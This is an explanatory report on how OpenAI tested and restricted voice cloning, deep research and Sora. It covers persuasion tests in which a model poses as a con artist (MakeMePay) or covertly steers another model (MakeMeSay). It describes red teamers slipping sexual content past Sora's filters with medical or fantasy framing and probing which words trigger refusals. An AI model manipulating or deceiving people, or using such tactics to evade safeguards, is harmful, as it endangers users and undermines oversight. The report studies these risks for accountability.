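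OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to name people from their voices, much as it had trained GPT-4 not to name them from their faces. GPT-4o refused in 98% of the cases where it should, up from 83% in an early version, and answered in 83% of the cases where it should, up from 70%. For example, it should attribute the words "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln when a speaker recites them. For faces in 2023, OpenAI had published the refusal rate but not how often the model answered when it should.

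OpenAI used Voice Engine as a testing tool, to convert written test questions into speech and to check whether GPT-4o served users with different voices equally well. That check included 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries. GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than on OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference was not significant, and its safety behaviour did not vary.

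During the limited early release of GPT-4o's new voice mode, OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing at all and built filters to block music. It listed these measures under copyright rather than impersonation.

### What other developers sold or withheld

Fortune noted that several start-ups were already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced its decision to hold back Voice Engine. Some sold it to the general public and others only to business customers such as entertainment studios.

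The large technology companies were more cautious with their research models. Microsoft introduced VALL-E in January 2023 in the paper *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. The researchers trained it on 60,000 hours of speech, and it could imitate speakers it had not been trained on. They warned that people might use it to impersonate someone or to fool systems that identify callers by voice. VALL-E also sometimes dropped, repeated or slurred words, so safety was not the only reason to keep it out of products in early 2023.

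This second reason had largely disappeared by June 2024, when Microsoft's researchers described the speech from its successor as on a par with human speech. In *VALL-E 2* (2024), they called the model "purely a research project" and said they had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. They repeated the two warnings and wrote that any real-world version should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a model for detecting synthetic speech. Their experiments assumed that the speaker had agreed, so they could not show how well a consent check would work.

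Meta had made a similar choice in June 2023 with Voicebox, another model that can imitate a voice from a short sample. It published the research and some audio examples but did not release the model or its code, citing the potential for misuse.

As a condition for release, Microsoft and OpenAI both wanted proof that speakers had agreed to have their voices cloned, while many of the companies already selling the technology accepted a customer's word.

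### Independent tests of consent checks

In June 2024, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* described the process at one such company, Lovo. Lovo asked customers to confirm that they had the necessary rights and would not use the result for anything illegal or deceptive. Providing contact details for the owner of the voice was optional.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, compared six voice-cloning services in a March 2025 report. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each service, using publicly available audio. Brookman (2025) testified to a US Senate subcommittee, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that they easily succeeded with four. NBC Miami gave more detail on the other two.

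| Service | Consent check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The customer ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | Researchers cloned the voice easily |
| Resemble AI | The customer records the audio live | Researchers easily got around the check with existing audio |
| Descript | The speaker records a specific consent statement | Somewhat effective, and hard to fake without another cloning service |

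Four of the six also required only a name, an email address or both to open an account. That makes it harder to trace a fraudulent clip to the person who made it, so Consumer Reports recommended collecting credit card details as well. Its other recommendations included having the speaker read a unique script, adding watermarks, and blocking the voices of public figures and phrases common in scams. It also suggested that companies consider supervising cloning themselves instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product, which is close to what OpenAI had done with its partners.

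The results support OpenAI's demand for a real consent check, but they appeared a year after its decision, so they can't have prompted it. They also concern only one of OpenAI's two conditions. Biometric Update reported that ElevenLabs said it already blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures and screened its customers. Consumer Reports used an employee's voice, so its test does not show whether the block on public figures works. The political consultant behind the Biden robocall had used ElevenLabs, according to Brookman, but one case from early 2024 is little evidence of how well the company's later safeguards work.

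In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America asked US authorities to act against Speechify (*Draft Complaint*, 2026). The company's voice-cloning tool now asked customers to read out a script, which seemed a stronger check than the old tick-box, but testers found that it did not verify whether they had read it. They cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure, and also used a clone of Biden's voice to deliver the message from the New Hampshire robocall.

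The complaint was written to persuade prosecutors and describes tests of only one company, but its central finding is specific and easy for others to check. The wider harm is harder to estimate. The complaint cites the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to impostor scams in 2025, but that figure includes scams that didn't involve a cloned voice.

Brookman's testimony includes accounts from people who received such calls. One Consumer Reports member, who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work, believed he was talking to his nephew. In an earlier case, reported by The Washington Post in 2019, a manager at a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary because he thought his boss had told him to. Criminals could therefore commit this kind of fraud before Voice Engine, though a better and cheaper tool might have helped them.

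### Custom voices in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept voice cloning restricted after the American election in November 2024. In March 2025 it released new speech models for developers, again with preset voices only. The Decoder reported that the company planned to allow custom voices while maintaining safety standards. The restriction lasted more than a year after the election, so the election may have influenced the original timing but cannot explain why the restriction continued.

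Access had widened by December 2025. In *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025), Salama announced "broader access to Custom Voices" for companies that wanted, for example, a customer-support agent with its own brand voice. OpenAI still limited the feature to eligible customers, "to ensure safe use", but did not say what made a customer eligible. It told others to contact its sales team.

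The announcement included many test results, all about quality. The new text-to-speech model made roughly 35% fewer word errors on two standard benchmarks, and a small conversational model followed instructions more accurately. OpenAI also said that custom voices now sounded more like the original sample, which would help an impostor as much as a company that has hired an actor. OpenAI published no accompanying figures on misuse or on the reliability of its consent check.

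ChatGPT users still choose from a fixed set of voices. OpenAI remastered the nine existing ones when it gave ChatGPT a new voice model, GPT-Live, in July 2026. In September it brought GPT-Live to the API, where customers again had to ask the sales team whether they were eligible for custom voices.

By late October 2026, OpenAI's guide for developers set out these conditions for copying a voice from a recording:

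- OpenAI must first approve the customer for the feature.
- The speaker records a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to make a synthetic one. Any departure from the wording makes the upload fail.
- The customer supplies a separate sample of up to 60 seconds, and the voice in it must match the one in the consent recording.
- Each organization can create at most 20 such voices.

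This meets the first of the two conditions OpenAI had set in 2024, at least in design. Matching the sample to the spoken consent is a much stronger check than a tick-box. It probably shares the weakness of Descript's method, since another service might be able to fake the consent statement. A fixed sentence also gives less protection than the unique script Consumer Reports recommended. Requiring customers to be approved adds a second barrier. The guide does not mention a no-go list for prominent voices, though OpenAI could still be running one.

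The consent recording, the speaker match and the limit on the number of voices all make misuse harder, which is evidence that the restrictions have a safety purpose. Safety may not be the only reason customers must go through a sales team, since a company might also require this to reserve a premium feature for large clients. OpenAI has not published its eligibility rules, which makes its reasons harder to determine.

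OpenAI places fewer restrictions on invented voices. Any API customer can describe a voice in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent, and have GPT-Live speak in it. An organization can save up to 100 such voices. Customers supply no recording and need no one's consent, but OpenAI tells them not to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and it does not allow children's voices. The dividing line is still whether the customer supplies the voice sample, as it was in 2023, when OpenAI first let the public use the model but not supply their own samples.

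Google also offers developers a way to copy a speaker's voice, described in *Voice replication*, part of its Gemini API documentation.

In the system card for GPT-Live, one of its newer voice models, OpenAI describes safety tests that transcribe users' speech, generate the model's response and assess whether that response is safe. The company built the tests around difficult cases that earlier voice models had handled poorly. Such tests can show whether the model gives dangerous advice, but a harmless sentence spoken in a stolen voice can still be part of a fraud. To judge OpenAI's decision to open custom voices, outsiders would need to know how often the consent check accepts a recording from the wrong person. OpenAI gave no such figure in the December 2025 announcement or the 2026 guide.

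## Deep research, the API and the persuasion tests, 2025

Deep research is an agent in ChatGPT that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 but did not offer it to outside developers through the API until June. In between, the company published a system card that reportedly gave unfinished work on persuasion as the reason for the API restriction, and then withdrew that explanation. OpenAI published dozens of test results for deep research, including results from three persuasion tests, whereas it had published no measurements of the risk when it held back Voice Engine. The dispute is over whether those tests influenced the decision to restrict API access.

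### From the launch to the system card

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February, first to subscribers on the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, who got up to 100 queries a month. OpenAI called the feature "very compute intensive" in *Introducing deep research* (2025). The company expected to extend access to the $20-a-month Plus plan in about a month, if all safety checks continued to meet its release standards. In a note added to the announcement a day later, OpenAI said it had rated the early version of o3, the reasoning model behind deep research, as medium risk and would publish a system card when Plus users got access.

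OpenAI kept to that plan. On 25 February it released the card and gave Plus users 10 queries a month, while Pro users now got 120 (Willison, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, argued in *AI 105 Hey There Alexa* that OpenAI could and should have published the card before Pro users got the feature. Paying customers had used the model for more than three weeks before its test results were published, although its overall rating was already public.

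| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | Released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in the API |
| 2 February | Opened deep research to Pro users in ChatGPT |
| 5 February | Extended it to Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
| 25 February | Opened it to Plus users and published the system card |
| 27 February | Released GPT-4.5, then its largest chat model, in the API |
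| April | Dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework |
| 16 April | Released o3 and o4-mini in the API |
| 24 April | Gave free users five queries a month with a lighter version |
| 24 June | Released two deep research models in the API |

The API dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, a running list of changes for developers.

### The withdrawn sentence

According to TechCrunch, OpenAI wrote in the first published version of the card that it would deploy the model only in ChatGPT, and not in the API, while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. TechCrunch later added a statement from OpenAI that the wording was wrong and that the persuasion work was separate from the API decision.

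The persuasion section of the current version of OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) does not mention the API, but it still includes the passage in which OpenAI said it was "actively working to reconsider" how it assessed real-world persuasion. OpenAI wrote that such persuasion depends on persuasive text and also on how someone personalizes the content, distributes it at scale and presents it to people over time. Influence operations that OpenAI had caught on its own platform often relied on repeated exposure or on people's emotional reliance.

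The sentence about the API turns that passage from a description of a weakness in OpenAI's tests into a reason to restrict access, so the edit changed how a reader would understand the decision.

The current card is still dated 25 February 2025, but its text may have changed since then. In OpenAI's web version, the table that should list the risks of deep research and their safeguards instead lists three of the framework's tracked risk categories. Persuasion is missing, although further down the same page OpenAI says its evaluations cover four categories and gives persuasion a rating. The three-category list matches the framework OpenAI adopted in April. Somebody probably pasted in the wrong table when converting the document. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that these cards can contain drafting errors.

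### The three persuasion tests

OpenAI assessed persuasion with one test that used human judges and two games between AI models.

| Test | What the model had to do | Amount of testing | Result for deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Write a reply that argues against someone's stated opinion | 3,000 human ratings | About the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies |
| MakeMePay | Pose as a con artist and get GPT-4o to hand over money | 1,000 conversations | Received a payment in 36% |
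| MakeMeSay | Get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without guessing it | 32 conversations per codeword | Won 24% |

ChangeMyView takes its name from a Reddit forum with 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One example in OpenAI's card is that guests should take off their shoes by default. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had models write their own replies to the posts. Human evaluators read the original post with either a human or an AI reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

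The percentile is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A model as good as the human writers would be at about 50%. Deep research and the other models OpenAI compared scored higher in about 80 to 90% of such pairings.

This is a strong result for the writing. But the evaluators judged how well a reply answered someone else's opinion, so the score does not measure how many people would change their own minds or how they would vote a month later. Each reply stood alone, so the score is also weak evidence about interactive persuasion.

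In MakeMePay, an interactive test, OpenAI told one model that it was a successful con artist and told GPT-4o, playing the victim, that it had just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI then counted how often the con artist got any money and how much it got in total. The two measures can differ widely. If a model received $10 in each of 360 conversations out of 1,000, its payment rate would be 36%, but it would have taken only 3.6% of the available $100,000.

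With 1,000 conversations, chance alone should shift a rate of 36% by only about 3 percentage points either way, so the figure is a fairly precise measure of how often this model could get money out of GPT-4o. The rate for people could differ because, unlike GPT-4o, they need their money and may remember being cheated.

In MakeMeSay, one model, the manipulator, gets a codeword such as "crate" and has to steer an ordinary conversation until another model says it, without saying it first. The manipulator loses if the other model never says the word, or can guess it once told about the game. OpenAI designed the test to measure deception, since the manipulator has to hide what it is doing.

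Deep research did worse at this than GPT-4o, and far worse than o3-mini, which won 62% of the time. OpenAI ran both games without web browsing because a conversation did not require it. That makes sense for the games, but it removed the ability that set deep research apart. A model trained to write long reports may be poor at steering a casual conversation.

OpenAI did not plot separate results for a version of deep research without safety training. It explained that the product version did not refuse these tasks, so its results already showed the most the model could do.

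### Why a medium rating allowed release

OpenAI rated deep research medium risk for persuasion and for the other three categories on its scorecard. Medium was low enough for release under the rule then in force. The Safety Advisory Group set the ratings with the help of "indicators", test results that would suggest a particular level of risk. On the ChangeMyView test, OpenAI noted that no model performed "far better than humans", which it defined as above the 95th percentile.

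The rule did not distinguish between ChatGPT and the API, so a score of 24% or 36% could not by itself justify allowing one and withholding the other. None of the three tests measured what an API changes, which is how many requests a customer can automate, what other software they can connect and how easily OpenAI can see what happens to the output.

OpenAI's argument about scale supported release. The company described deep research as ["ill-suited to scaled persuasion campaigns"] because the model needed a lot of computing power, took a long time to respond and had low usage limits. Someone running a mass campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

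The usage limits made this part of the argument quite persuasive for ChatGPT. A Pro subscriber paid $200 for 120 queries, or about $1.67 each, and a Plus subscriber who used only deep research paid $2 each. Neither could generate thousands of tailored messages a day from one account. But OpenAI sets those limits, and an API normally lets customers pay for much more use, so the argument would have needed checking again before an API release.

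A campaign could use deep research once, to produce a well-sourced report on a local dispute, and then have a cheaper model turn that report into thousands of posts. OpenAI compared the models as alternatives, and the published tests did not cover using them together.

OpenAI also said that it had trained its reasoning models, including deep research, to refuse political persuasion tasks, and that it monitored for persuasion risks and investigated suspected influence operations and improper political activity. It did not publish how often the models refused such tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how well the training worked or whether OpenAI thought it was good enough for the API.

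### The other risks OpenAI measured

Deep research's results on hacking and biology would have been stronger safety reasons to keep it out of the API than its persuasion results. It was the first model OpenAI had rated medium for cybersecurity. In biology, OpenAI wrote that several of its tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Crossing that threshold would have raised the rating to high and barred release under the rule.

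To test hacking ability, OpenAI gave the model more than 100 competition challenges in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

| Level of challenge | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% |
| College | 55% | 91% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% |

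With browsing, the model scored much higher on hacking challenges, often because it found published solutions. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or answers online, its single-attempt success rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional challenges and from 56.8% to 39% on college challenges. After this correction, the model did about equally well with and without browsing.

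Mowshowitz was not fully convinced by the correction, since real attackers can also find useful hints online. That is a fair objection to excluding every hint, but looking up the exact answer to a published puzzle is different, because attackers can't look up the answer to a company's undisclosed weakness. OpenAI itself cautioned that these competitions are much simpler than real attacks, in which a hacker has to combine several weaknesses and avoid being noticed.

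A version of the model without safety training scored above 20% on questions about each stage of creating a biological threat. The released version refused and scored 0% on all the physical steps. Biosecurity experts with limited access to both versions judged that the average novice would still not be fully able to create such a threat with the model's help.

Deep research could also collect scattered information about a private person into one profile. OpenAI prepared new training data to address this and added a blocklist. On 55 test requests written by hand, the released system scored 0.96 out of 1 for following the company's rules on personal data, compared with 0.69 for a version without these protections. On 200 machine-written requests, the scores were 0.98 and 0.78. External red teamers also found a case in which deep research identified the social media and communication channels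 of a group known for promoting violence.

These results show how OpenAI used testing to work on the safeguards for deep research. It trained the model further on the kinds of requests it was worried about, measured the change and then widened access. It had also used the weeks after the Pro launch for what it called "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". But it did not publish what scores would have led it to delay access for Plus users further.

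Mowshowitz agreed that a medium rating looked right overall. He saw no substantial progress over earlier models in ChangeMyView or MakeMeSay, but some in MakeMePay. Persuasion was therefore an odd category to single out. Deep research had improved more obviously on its predecessors in hacking, and OpenAI was more worried about how close its models were to the next level in biology.

### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

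In April 2025 OpenAI finished rethinking persuasion, at least for the purposes of its release rule, by removing the category. The new Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
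- Net new: people could not already cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement became the tracked categories. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria and that many needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

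Persuasion meets some of the criteria more easily than others. Propaganda can contribute to severe harm, as when a campaign leads people to refuse treatment during an epidemic. But it usually works slowly, through many people's decisions, and it existed long before chatbots, so the last two criteria are a serious obstacle. AI could still make propaganda cheap enough to count as new.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is more troubling. OpenAI had admitted in February that its tests missed much of what makes persuasion work in practice. Poor tests are a reason to doubt the ratings based on them, but they aren't evidence that the danger is small. A developer that stops tracking a risk for lack of good tests also has less reason to build better ones.

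Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline saying that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The headline is slightly misleading, because OpenAI had rated deep research only medium for persuasion. In practice, the change meant that OpenAI no longer had to rate persuasion before releasing a model.

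Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that dropping the category was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on technology policy, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since children and people living under authoritarian governments may be especially vulnerable. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the medium rating in February, also objected.

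Radsch is describing a kind of harm that a threshold of thousands of deaths tends to miss, such as a chatbot talking one lonely teenager into something dangerous. OpenAI has other policies for such cases, but they do not make release depend on a published score.

OpenAI does not appear to have restored persuasion to its list of tracked categories since. In August 2026 it still used the April 2025 definition of critical hacking ability to assess Astra, which suggests that the list of three categories also remained in force.

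### The API release in June

On 24 June 2025 OpenAI released two deep research models in the API, one based on o3 and the other on the smaller o4-mini. Developers could now start research tasks from their own software and connect the models to their own data. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* gave these prices:

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
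|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | $10 | $40 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | $2 | $8 |

The larger model was still expensive. A task that read a million tokens and wrote a million would cost $50 before search charges, and one developer reported that a badly chosen setting had used up a million tokens without producing any output. The smaller model cost a fifth as much. Its price of $8 per million tokens written was no more than that of ordinary o3 at the time, which weakened OpenAI's February argument that deep research was too expensive for a mass campaign.

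OpenAI did not mention persuasion or a new assessment of it in the release announcement. The safety section of *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide for developers using the models, covers prompt injection and leaks of private data. It advises developers to connect only to data sources they trust and to keep records of what the model does. These measures protect the developer and its customers, whereas in a persuasion campaign the developer would be the one misusing the model.

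OpenAI may have run persuasion tests on the June models without publishing the results, though its framework no longer required such tests. No public persuasion result explains why OpenAI withheld deep research from the API in February and released it there in June.

OpenAI shut down both models on 23 July 2026 and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. It had announced the shutdown in April, along with those of many other older models. By then, deep research in ChatGPT had also changed and could search within sites the user chose or connect to other apps.

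### A precaution or a drafting error

The withdrawn sentence has two possible explanations. OpenAI may have kept the model out of the API because of concerns about persuasion and later disowned that reason. Or somebody may have mistakenly connected two unrelated facts, that OpenAI was rethinking its persuasion tests and that deep research was not in the API.

The sentence itself is the main evidence that the precaution was real. It gave a specific reason for a specific restriction, in a safety document that presumably several people had read before publication. The reason also made sense, because OpenAI was worried about personalization and distribution at scale, and an API makes both easier. If a company is unsure how to measure a risk that grows with automation, it is reasonable to keep the model in its own app for a while.

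The other models OpenAI offered in the API are evidence against this explanation. Developers had been able to use o3-mini since 31 January, and it was smaller and faster than deep research and much better at MakeMeSay. GPT-4o, which also beat deep research in that game, was available too. Two days after publishing the card, OpenAI added GPT-4.5 and advertised its "high 'EQ'" and its grasp of what users want, both of which are useful for persuasion. If OpenAI had been keeping models out of the API until it understood persuasion, it would have had at least as much reason to hold back these three.

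Product timing and computing demands could also explain the wait. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, and OpenAI did not release o3 itself in the API until 16 April. Opening deep research to developers in February would have given them a form of OpenAI's next flagship reasoning model two months early. OpenAI had also said from the start that the feature used a great deal of computing power. It introduced a cheaper version in April and released deep research in the API two months later.

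This order of events fits well with OpenAI keeping the model out of the API for reasons of capacity and product planning. It doesn't completely rule out concern about persuasion, because OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its framework in April, which could have removed that obstacle without any new test.

A drafting error seems the likelier explanation, mainly because of o3-mini and GPT-4.5, but both readings may be partly right. The people who wrote about persuasion may have believed that their unfinished work was delaying the API release, while those in charge of the release had other reasons. In that case, the sentence would have been an honest account of what one team thought, and OpenAI's correction would also have been true.

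Internal records could settle whether the delay was a precaution. The most useful would be a note from before 25 February explaining why deep research was not yet in the API, or a release plan that made the API conditional on a persuasion test with a stated pass mark. Earlier drafts of the card would show who added the sentence and whether anyone questioned it. If the plan listed only computing capacity and the release of o3, the case for calling the delay a precaution would fail. Outsiders have none of these documents, and OpenAI's brief correction did not give its actual reason for the delay.

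Competition limited what OpenAI's caution could have achieved. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered developers a deep research model through its Sonar API. Anyone who wanted automated research reports for a persuasion campaign could have tried that model. OpenAI's caution could still have been useful, since its model may have been better, but the competition gave the company a commercial reason to avoid a long delay.

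### Human experiments on persuasion

Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on people in ways that OpenAI's three tests did not. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, pointed out that many studies of AI persuasion measure whether a model can write text as good as a person's. ChangeMyView is close to this. He contrasted these studies with an experiment by researchers in several countries, in which people answered quiz questions while a persuader tried to lead them to a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than human persuaders, whether the answer was correct or false.

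That experiment measured what people did after a conversation. However, a wrong quiz answer has few consequences, and people have less reason to defend it than a political conviction.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) directly tested how conversations with AI affect political opinions. Their three experiments involved almost 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training to persuade made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the conversation to the individual or using a bigger model.

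The most persuasive approaches filled the conversation with facts and claims, and they also made the models less accurate. Personalization, which OpenAI had named in February as a gap in its tests, mattered less than many people feared. But a research agent's main strength is supplying a lot of relevant information, so its long, "structured arguments" may have been less of a handicap than OpenAI assumed. The experiments did not test deep research itself, and a long report can only persuade people who read it.

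The results of a developer's tests also depend heavily on the model's training and instructions. OpenAI could rate a model medium as released, and a customer could still make it considerably more persuasive. The API gives customers more control over the instructions than ChatGPT does, and for some models it also let them do further training.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) contains a newer comparison, in which models tried to reverse an attitude.

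| Model | Successful persuasion | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8% | 4.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 5.21 |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.1% | 3.97 |
| Qwen3-Max | 95.5% | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 2.69 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 82.2% | 3.64 |

Doubao and GPT-5.2 succeeded about equally often, but Doubao's average shift was about a third larger. The table suggests that success rates are now too close to the maximum to separate the leading models, so the size of the shift is more informative. Claude's 98.8% success rate does not mean that it could convert 98.8% of voters, because the researchers define persuasion as changing the opinions of humans or of other models, and a shift within an experiment may not last outside it.

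### Tests of willingness to persuade

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, tested how willing models are to argue for harmful beliefs. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), its researchers asked one model to talk another into a belief and counted how often it tried, whether or not it succeeded. This makes the test closer to a refusal test than to MakeMePay, where OpenAI counted only conversations that led to a payment.

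The researchers shared an early version of the work with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Afterwards, the current version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts to persuade on topics that almost everyone considers harmful. In preliminary tests, the newly released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost none. Given the timing, the disclosure may have helped with Gemini, although Google could already have been working on the problem.

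Google's improvement did not last. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, with topics that included radicalization and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without any jailbreak, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted to persuade in 35% of cases. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in less than 10%. Of the twelve models in the 2025 study, only two small, older ones had been more compliant than Gemini 3 Pro, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

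At least one instruction in the follow-up told the model that it was taking part in a research study on persuasion. This may have made some models more likely to comply, so the rates could be different with other wording. But a real propagandist could easily copy that explanation, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still mostly refused.

Kowal and colleagues also found that harmful persuasion attempts by OpenAI's models kept falling after August 2025, by which time OpenAI had already removed persuasion from its framework. Removing the category evidently did not stop OpenAI from training its models to refuse on extreme topics, where it is easiest to agree that a model should refuse. An influence operation would more likely ask for ordinary-looking arguments about taxes or immigration, each of which a model might reasonably write for a student or a campaign volunteer. A low score on extreme topics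 is weak evidence of how many such requests a model would fulfil.

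## Sora and video of real people, 2024 to 2026

Two months before it launched deep research, OpenAI released Sora, a model that makes short videos from text, images or other videos. With Sora, the company worried more about convincing footage, especially deepfakes (fake videos of real people), than about persuasive writing. It sold Sora to ordinary subscribers but stopped most of them from uploading a photo or video of a person for the model to animate. OpenAI changed this restriction twice before closing the Sora app in April 2026.

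| Date | Access to Sora | Rule for real people |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Preview clips only | No public use |
| 9 December 2024 | Adult ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers in most countries | Only a pilot group could upload images or videos of people |
| 30 September 2025 | Sora 2, by invitation | No uploads of photorealistic people, but users could record themselves and share their likeness |
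| By 23 March 2026 | Sora 2 | Users could upload photos of people after declaring that they had consent |
| 26 April 2026 | App and website closed | |

### Testing before the launch

OpenAI first showed clips made with Sora on 15 February 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Sora (text-to-video model)*. The company said it wanted to consult artists, policymakers and others before giving the public access, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). Early that year, red teamers tested a version of the model without the safeguards planned for the product. From September into December, outside red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations from the product itself while OpenAI was still adding safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024).

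The red teamers got sexual content past the safeguards by using medical or fantasy settings, until OpenAI added further protections. They also used suggestive wording and metaphors, and learned over many attempts which words triggered refusals and how to avoid them. Sometimes a red teamer would upload the most worrying video Sora had produced so far and use it as the starting point for a worse one that no single prompt could have produced.

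A harmless photo of a real person can be used to make a harmful video. Red teamers tested Sora's upload and editing tools with publicly available and AI-generated images, and found gaps in the filters on both the uploads and the finished videos. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger classifiers to stop people from turning permitted uploads into sexual, violent or deepfake videos.

OpenAI used these findings to adjust its prompt filters, its lists of blocked words and the thresholds at which its classifiers stopped a video. It also reused the red teamers' prompts in its evaluations, alongside requests from early users and test prompts written by GPT-4. OpenAI set stricter thresholds for uploaded images than for text. After evaluating how well the system blocked nudity, it tightened moderation further for uploads that included people. This is the clearest published link between a test and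 Sora's treatment of real people, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the feature to only some users.

Over nine months, more than 300 artists and other early testers in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests, and some of their feedback led OpenAI to loosen its rules. Artists said that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without one. Those files still carried C2PA metadata, a standard signed record of where a file came from, but viewers have to look for it. Artists also told OpenAI that animating images of people was a powerful creative tool, so the company knew before the launch that the feature was valuable as well as risky.

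### What the filters caught

OpenAI tested its nudity filters on about 200 requests that they should have blocked. Checking the request alone stopped 97.25%, and also checking the finished video raised this to 97.59%, or only about one more request. Around five got through both checks, but the sample is so small that the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

OpenAI ran a larger test on the classifier it built to recognize people under 18 in images. It wanted to reject every request to animate a realistic picture of a child but allow cartoons and drawings.

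| Type of image | Number tested | Classified as a child | Correct under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

The percentages here follow from OpenAI's counts. In the card, OpenAI seems to have swapped the two figures for adults.

The classifier missed 34 of the children in realistic images, about 2%. Its overall precision was 81%, mostly because it classified nearly a third of the drawn children as real. Among realistic images, about 98% of its flags were correct. OpenAI had chosen to be cautious with minors, and wrongly blocking a cartoon does much less harm than animating a photo of a real child. The company also warned that such models can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but it did not publish results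 by race.

OpenAI also tested a filter for deceptive election videos on about 500 model-written prompts. It caught 98.23% of the violations, and about one in nine of the prompts it flagged was a false alarm. This is a good result, but people trying to deceive voters may phrase their requests differently from the test prompts.

None of these figures measures how well Sora prevented deepfakes of people who had not agreed to appear. OpenAI described a monitor for prompts about a person's likeness, a filter for harmful or misleading depictions, and a tool that rewrote prompts to remove public figures' names, but it published no error rates for any of them. A nudity or violence filter would not catch a fake of a politician entering a hotel. Testers could have checked for such fakes by uploading photos of recognizable people, asking for ordinary but false scenes, and counting how many videos Sora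 produced.

### The likeness pilot

OpenAI called the limited access to uploads of people a "likeness pilot". The card described animating a real person's photo or video as "a vector of potential misuse" and said OpenAI would open the feature to a subset of users, monitor them closely and learn from how they used it. Uploads showing minors remained prohibited. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Sora is here* (2024), that it would extend the feature to more users as it refined its protections against deepfakes.

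This is a coherent reason to start small, since a pilot can reveal uses that red teamers did not think of and fewer people can do harm while the developer watches. But OpenAI did not say what result would end the pilot. It could have set a maximum share of uploads that depicted someone without consent, for example, or a minimum share of harmful attempts that the filters had to stop. Without such a threshold, OpenAI could widen access or keep it limited whatever the monitoring showed.

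It is also unclear who was in the pilot. OpenAI wrote of "a small group of early testers". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator for ChatGPT subscribers*, only Pro subscribers could animate photos of people. In an undated discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, one user wrote that a photo had failed on their own account but worked on a Pro subscriber's. Another had heard that even a Pro account did not solve the problem. Pro subscribers probably had better access than others, but these accounts don't show whether all of them had it or when they got it.

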